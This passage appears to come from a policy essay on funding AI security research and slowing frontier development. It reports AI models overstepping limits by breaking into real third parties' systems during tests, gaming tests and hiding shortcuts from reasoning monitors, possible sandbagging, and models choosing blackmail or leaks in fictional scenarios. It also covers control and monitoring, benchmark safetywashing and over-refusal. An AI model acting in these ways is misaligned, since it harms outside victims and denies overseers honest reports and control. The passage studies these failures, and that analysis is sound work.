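Amodei gives a more positive account of the same months. In a reply that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says Anthropic kept its strongest models from general release between February and June so that selected partners could use them for defence, and that many companies secured their systems in that time. Both accounts could be true if large companies fixed their own systems while open-source software waited for fixes. In that case, a fund that paid only for finding bugs would add to the backlog of unfixed bugs, so it should also pay the people who maintain the code.

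### Training models and reading them

Better software would not have prevented some of this year's incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into third parties' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet.

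Something similar happened when Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In both cases the testers had switched off the safeguards on the models customers use.

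Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in reports on earlier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but had not yet removed them.

Google found in October that penalising bad behaviour in training, the obvious remedy, can make things worse. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automatic monitors to check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which on its own would suggest that the penalty had worked, but the share of shortcuts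 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This was a single accident, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The lesson is easy to apply, though, since a developer only has to keep such penalties away from the written reasoning. Google's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls this monitoring one of the company's most effective techniques and says the company avoids training directly against its monitors. A careless penalty might have destroyed the written evidence the Hugging Face investigators relied on. thezvi warns that monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more thinking without writing it down.

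Interpretability might eventually remove the need to trust what a model writes. Researchers have long thought that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, mixes several unrelated concepts, and they have built tools to separate those concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if one counts their positive and negative signals separately. In November, Anthropic researchers independently found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

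If these results hold for the largest models, researchers could study the neurons directly, which would make the work cheaper. But a plan to deceive would presumably involve many neurons acting together, so researchers who knew what every neuron did would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Neither finding gives developers a way to certify that a model has no such plan.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

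Until interpretability can do that, developers judge models mainly by testing them, and several problems are making the tests less reliable. Anthropic's models score too well on the best task-based tests for the results to distinguish them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Scores can also depend on whether a question is multiple-choice, as Anthropic acknowledged in research described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests in March, and thezvi reports that Google's Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessor did.

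In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages and covers its models up to mid-July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The first of the eight claims behind the rating is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. Anthropic says it could be wrong because its models might have more of this ability than it believes, might recognise tests more often, or might change suddenly as they grow.

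METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

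The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limits of the models of that time. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that one of its models posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed because other evidence showed that the model could not do this, but said Anthropic's own evidence would probably not have convinced it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

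Security research did not produce a model's weakness, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capability research is removing that weakness about twice as fast as before. If the other safeguards don't improve, the main reason for calling the risk low will disappear.

Supporters of a security budget can argue that their money should fill this gap. A sceptic can answer that Anthropic has a large safety staff and still could not produce evidence that satisfied a friendly reviewer. The review supports the first view somewhat better, because METR objected to particular weaknesses, such as poor monitoring, that more engineers and outside testers could work on. It does not show how much money that work would need, or whether better monitoring would be enough for a much more capable model.

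A fund could usefully aim to produce evidence that would persuade an independent evaluator that a model is safe even if it were capable of doing great harm. A deadline for producing this evidence would also give governments the clear test of failure that Fox's Global Alignment Fund needs.

### Money, people and access

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives research grants, in July 2025 with £15 million. New partners had brought the total to about £27 million by February 2026. The project received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60 of them, or about one in 13, across eight countries. Even if those 60 used up all the money, funding every applicant at the same average cost would take £360 million, or about $480 million. That is roughly an eighth of what Fox's fund would raise in a year.

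The British round therefore supports a much larger budget than today's, but not one as large as Fox's right away. Reviewers presumably rejected many proposals for good reasons, so a fund with $3.6 billion a year would soon need to bring new people into the field or spend heavily on computing.

Recruiting safety researchers takes time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on safety. The figure of 200 is probably too low now, since one British programme found 60 projects worth funding. But if the supply of researchers is small and slow to grow, a sudden increase in funding mostly raises their pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that higher US government research spending had significantly raised scientists' wages,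 and that standard estimates of the spending's effectiveness might therefore be 30–50% too high.

Researchers from other fields could help, but they don't switch easily. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on particular topics. He found that it took a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. The researchers who did pursue these grants seemed to be more productive, which may have made up for the extra cost. Recruiting should be easier in security research than in medicine in one respect, because the engineers who build AI models already have many of the necessary skills, but AI companies also want to hire them.

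Some people who do this work at the companies are leaving for reasons unrelated to money. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said the industry needed a change of culture as well as new rules, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. That week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute. Funding more safety staff would achieve little if managers ignored them.

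Outside researchers also depend on the companies for access to models and data. The companies sometimes cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four took part. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access still depends on company policy. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, which could take away any authority METR has.

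Larger budgets can further weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside examiner that works inside the company, and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in AI safety over five years. They also run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them.

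Technical research can reduce how much outsiders have to trust AI companies. An evaluator who tests a model usually cannot confirm that customers get the same one. FlashProve, a prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. For a reply of about 1,000 tokens, the proof takes up 19 megabytes and a computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as writing the reply. A company that proved one in every thousand replies, chosen at random, would add about 7% to its computing costs, and a regulator could reasonably demand this. The method confirms which model wrote a reply but not whether the model is safe.

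OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a shortage of chips, which more money can relieve fairly quickly. Models of a slowdown also depend heavily on how much each extra chip improves safety, which is a separate question. A shortage of ideas is harder to fix. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it has become safer or has only learned in training to game them. Because nobody yet knows which measurements will work, grants for many different approaches make more sense than a large bet on one.

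### Whether AI can do the research in time

Some of the people closest to the work think there is too little time for ordinary research programmes. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, told an audience in November that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. thezvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but probably not the typical case, and has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well. Mother Jones found that most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

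A few years is a short time for academic research, since a doctoral student who starts in 2027 might finish in 2031. If MIRI is right that alignment could take several generations of researchers, no budget would be large enough to solve it in time at the present pace of AI development.

The main reply is that AI systems can now do much of the work. The proofs for 123 libraries are one example, and Anthropic's search for further break-ins is another. After the first incidents, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At one minute per transcript, reading the 9.2 million would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

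The search also shows the danger of relying on AI labour. In July Anthropic used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts. The search appeared complete, but the agents had missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

AI does much worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found this when they had models design evaluations, a task central to security research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated parts of the company's research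 but had not significantly sped up the whole process.

Naam adds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Slower progress would give security researchers more time but weaker AI assistants.

Anthropic takes seriously a version of MIRI's objection to trusting unaligned systems with alignment work. Its August report assesses the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model secretly does worse work than it could, including on safety research. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but a model with the covert capabilities that worry Anthropic could also write a falsely reassuring one.

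The proof project avoids this problem because Rocq checks every step, whoever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that each statement describes the property people care about, but that is much less work than reading 180 million lines. Transcript searches allow a weaker check, in which staff plant known incidents and count how many the AI finds. A fund could therefore spend heavily now on AI labour for cybersecurity and much of monitoring. No comparable check exists for the claim that a model will keep its goals once it is powerful enough to resist correction, so even a very large supply of AI labour on that problem would depend on the few people able to judge its answers.

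## Whether security research also speeds up AI development

It is hard for governments and companies to pay for security research without also paying for AI capability. Alignment researchers developed the training method that turned language models into popular products, and attackers can also use the tools that defenders use to find software bugs. If enough of the security budget ended up advancing capability, security researchers would have less time to finish their work.

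### From alignment research to ChatGPT

The best-known example of security research that also sped up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give the answers people prefer. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers they will like. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. This lets people teach behaviour that they recognise but could not spell out in rules.

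Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards controlling much more capable systems. He knew it had fundamental problems, but the fixes he had in mind also required models to learn from expensive human judgements. Most researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, and he wanted to show it could be done.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also turned out to be commercially valuable. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method and released that November, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google and Microsoft soon raced to add chatbots to their search engines.

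That month, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter attributed ChatGPT's success to its free, convenient chat window.

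The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, the next-best method gave a product that nobody could sell. The example is suggestive, but it depends on that guess.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, and that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted had three to five times as much effect per dollar as ordinary AI spending, because more of it went towards general AI. That would raise the estimate of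 one to two weeks to three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, an effect neither of them could estimate in weeks.

Christiano argued more generally that security researchers contribute little to capability because they are few and are not trying to. This was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as security budgets grow. If companies spent a third of their AI research budgets on security, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, security researchers would no longer be a small group, and their accidental contributions could add up.

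### Other routes

Security research can also speed up AI by making products fit to sell. No company could sell a household robot that occasionally injured a child. Once researchers fixed that fault, the company could sell the robot and spend the revenue on a more capable one, even if a rarer and worse fault remained. Work on failures that customers notice is therefore likely to bring in investment, while work on failures that would appear only in far more capable systems has less commercial value, at least for now.

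Knowledge of how models work can help people design better ones. In late 2022 a team led from Stanford was trying to improve an alternative to the transformer. It tested existing versions on tasks borrowed from Anthropic's interpretability research on how transformers copy patterns from earlier in a text. Those versions did badly, so the team changed the design until it did well. Similarly, commenters on Christiano's post worried that researchers who deliberately create a scheming model in order to study it may have to give it some of the abilities that make scheming possible.

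Defensive tools are the clearest example of dual use. Finding a bug helps the defender only if someone fixes it before an attacker finds it, and, as Schneier complained, fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Formal verification is less useful to attackers, since they can use a proof that a program cannot crash only to rule out places to look.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automating AI research could affect whether offensive abilities arrive before the defences against them. It adds that safety may be harder to speed up than capability, because safety is harder to measure. A fund that built AI agents to run security experiments could therefore help capability teams more than its own grantees.

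### Safety tests that measure ability

A funder also has to know whether a project has made AI safer or only better at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the differences between the models. They then compared how the models ranked on that score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%.

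| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
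| TAP | Resisting an AI that rewords harmful requests | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They add that researchers have a similar reason to present capability work as safety work in grant applications.

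These correlations show that more capable models score higher on many safety tests whether or not anyone has worked on safety, not that security research makes models more capable. The lower rows matter just as much to a funder, because flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse as models improved, so nobody can expect ordinary development to fix them.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score, a common measure that also rewards correct answers, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

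Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, but newer work on more models supports much of what they found. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. BBQ accuracy, a measure of bias that companies often report, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. A model can fail this test because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

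Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did measure something separate from capability. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the tests partly measured general caution. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety tests may only mean that safety has many parts.

Agents are a more important case because they act instead of answering questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models from 2024–25. Models that knew more were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). Expanding the second comparison to 40 models shrank the correlation to −16%, too weak to distinguish from zero.

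Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They had too few models from each company to say what caused the differences. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives more direct evidence that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than growth in general ability would predict. Developers can therefore improve safety separately from general ability, at least for the failures that researchers know how to train against.

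### Spillovers as a reason to fund the work

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, sees it as a selling point that safety research can speed up AI development. In early 2025 it argued that alignment could become the "clean energy" of AI, though policymakers tend to think safety slows progress. It has since republished the essay as *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Solar power once looked like an expensive luxury, but its price fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to under $0.30, and in many places it now costs less than fossil fuels. AE Studio expects alignment to follow the same path, because customers want models that reliably do as they ask. It lists ten recent papers in which techniques described as safety measures also improved performance.

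The argument is politically useful in Washington, where few officials want to slow AI down. Other plans leave it to regulators to get companies to adopt safety techniques, but companies will adopt a technique without being told to if it makes their products better.

The comparison with solar power fails because a solar panel can replace a coal plant, whereas RLHF made the most advanced models more useful without replacing anything dangerous. Public money is also harder to justify for a technique that pays for itself, since companies would fund it anyway. AE Studio concedes that the techniques on its list are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence. It wants governments to back neglected and risky projects, some of which might have no commercial use for years. That is a better argument for a public fund than the spillovers are, though AE Studio does this kind of research and stands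 to gain from the funding.

### Security research as cover for racing

Some opponents think the greater harm is political, because safety teams, test scores and published risk ratings reassure the public, so politicians feel less pressure to restrain the companies and the race continues. Ren and colleagues give this view some support, noting that companies try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that merely track capability, especially when regulators or the public are watching.

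A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, describes another way the research could backfire. ("P doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Without regulation, companies can choose whether to act on a safety finding. Cautious companies add the recommended checks and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. Their lead then grows because better models attract more investment and help build their successors. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, at the expense of research if necessary.

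According to the post, the weakest step in its argument is probably the claim that caution slows a company down. The evidence so far is against this claim, because Anthropic, the post's example of a cautious company, set a record on a capability index in November. The post acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, but predicts that this will change.

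This objection and the one about RLHF cannot both apply to the same technique. Reckless companies will adopt a technique that makes models more useful, but it will also speed up progress for everyone. A technique that only adds expense does not speed anyone up, but reckless companies will skip it. A funder can leave useful techniques to the market, while a government may need to make the expensive ones compulsory.

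*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and an evaluation is far less useful if nobody can hold back a model that fails it. But evaluations can also help create the will to hold models back, which is the main reply to the claim that research only provides cover. Amodei's call for pacing drew on the Hugging Face break-in, which outside researchers had shown to be more serious than OpenAI's first account suggested. METR's work also gave the public its best estimate of how fast AI is accelerating its own development.

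The same evaluators also reassure people. A government that wanted to do nothing could quote METR's October judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low and leave out the criticisms. Research is more likely to be used to justify inaction when the company being studied controls what is published, so a fund that wanted to avoid this would insist on its grantees' right to publish unfavourable findings.

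### Speeding up protection relative to danger

Few technologies are wholly safe or dangerous, so some researchers ask how a project changes the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into a guide for governments and other funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They modeled it on climate policy, which brings forward low-emission technologies to limit the damage from fossil fuels.

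A funder can delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, as alignment does for AI. Defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, as repaired software does against AI hackers. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk. For instance, a model that only reads medical scans might do the work a hospital needs without having the abilities of a general model. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, explains that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and finds that both are sometimes possible. The 2022 paper stresses that the approach does not replace wider regulation.

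Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away and protection against it is six years away, leaving a year of exposure. A research programme brings the protection forward by two years, but its results leak and bring the danger forward by a month. The protection now arrives eleven months before the danger, so the research was worth doing despite the leak.

The calculation is harder when the research may fail, because it can still speed up AI development. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of bringing protection forward by a year, its expected gain is about five weeks. That is more than Christiano's highest estimate for the whole effect of ChatGPT, but within the three to ten weeks implied by his critic's figures. A funder would therefore approve or reject a project with RLHF's commercial appeal depending on whose figures it believed. The disagreement would hardly matter for a project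 with almost no commercial use.

### Choosing what to fund

The security research least likely to speed up AI development is often unglamorous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for research that the United States and China could share without helping each other build stronger AI. It rates ways of verifying claims about AI systems, and shared safety procedures, as less risky than shared infrastructure and joint testing. A method for proving how much computing a training run used doesn't show anyone how to train a better model, but software for running safety experiments may also speed up capability experiments. Joint testing can expose secrets, for instance about weapons. A funder inside one country would worry less about secrets but could use the same ranking to judge which research is likely to speed up AI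 development.

Ren and colleagues want researchers to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. A funder could require this, and could also ask applicants to show an improvement on a fixed model, so that the gain cannot come from switching to a better one. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to drop these practices once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer measures designed to exclude general ability, like the one for calibration error. They also favor work on problems that persist or worsen as models grow.

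A safety test can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A fund that chose tests only for their independence from capability could end up paying for ones like this.

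Results that help attackers need their own publication rule. A fund could withhold the details of a bug until users have the fix. Methods that make models more useful are harder to contain, because the companies best able to apply them would also profit most from doing so.

Strict rules would also exclude some good work. A funder who rejected anything with commercial potential would have turned down Christiano's RLHF project in 2017. He still thinks the project was worthwhile, because it fixed basic problems with language models and moved researchers closer to the harder ones. He also says that RLHF work does not automatically count as alignment work, and that researchers should have to argue that a project addresses an important failure. A fund could ask every applicant for that argument and an estimate of how much the project would speed up AI development.

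## Slowing development while funding security research

When campaigners asked AI laboratories to pause in 2023, Dario Amodei objected that nobody had said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had few dangerous behaviours to study. Amodei compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

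By September 2026 he had changed his mind. Current models cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now observe the failures they want to prevent. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time: more careful day-to-day operations, interpretability and longer testing.

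Some of this work mainly needs time and staff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei blamed Anthropic's incidents partly on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out, a problem engineers can fix. He also admitted that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Nobody knows whether two years would change that. MIRI would add that developers may not learn from the failures of weak systems how to control a system that could overpower them.

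### The September and November plans

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, who would have desks, badges and laptops like employees and could publish their conclusions without editorial control. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This coordination could break antitrust law, so the US government would have to grant an exemption. Third, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, perhaps for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought such a limit was barely possible and compared it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

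Infobae objected that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do by itself was let others watch. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a US law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

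The other two parts of the outline would slow development. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The law would also either cap the compute that companies use for capability research or forbid models above a certain capability that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, under which a company that solved its security problems quickly would lose little time.

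Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The question matters because a treaty that bound China would remove the first objection but leave the other two. thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely or how he would notice if he were wrong.

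### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by then. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

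The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, Fortune (2026) reported. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of November, dozens of technical staff had also moved, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others were in the process of moving. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters, which make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

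These transfers are a better answer to Amodei's 2023 question than the delay alone, because they show who is using the time and for what. They also leave fewer people working on capability. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so some of the lost progress will return when the large run starts. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one of the extra years Amodei hopes for.

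Anthropic also adopted a weaker form of its proposed waiting rule. For 14 days after training an advanced model, the company will not use it to make later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

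### OpenAI's response

Sam Altman endorsed pacing in September and told companies not to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Earlier industry safety rules mostly covered the release of finished models. The change matters because a developer was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

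A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and society could raise those limits as security research and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also discloses that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

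OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it early and with few resources. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal also does not fix the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for exceeding it.

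The two companies therefore agree that safeguards should come before further capability but disagree about who should enforce the rule. Amodei would have a regulator do it, while OpenAI would rely on shared standards. OpenAI's own experience is a reason to prefer a regulator. The company complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same, and under shared standards it still would not know unless somebody had the right to check compliance.

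### Too little, or good for business

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. In his view, Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Others call the company's campaign regulatory capture, in which a leading firm shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is debating AI rules openly and is wary of the industry.

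Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that only the company knows when it had meant to start training, and only it will decide when security is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the share sale. That makes the announcement less of a concession, but it is also some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but a six-week delay clearly did not worry them.

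Both sides of the debate can cite Anthropic's record. Earlier in 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training if capability outpaced its ability to ensure safety, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists $500 billion in computing deals among the ways the company speeds up the race, according to thezvi's account of his exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the company's support for export controls and for a Californian safety law. In early November ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

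A company can benefit from a good rule, so its motives do not settle whether the rule would work. Evidence of how companies keep their commitments is more useful. Anthropic abandoned a strict promise once keeping it became expensive, and its new promises are looser. A law would stop companies from abandoning commitments this way, but the proposed law would still let rivals abroad continue development.

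### Gan's model of a slowdown beside a rival

Neither company estimates how much danger a slowdown would remove. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the problem with a foreign rival included. The inputs are illustrative, so the results are not forecasts. As in his paper on security compute, Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others because nobody has measured them.

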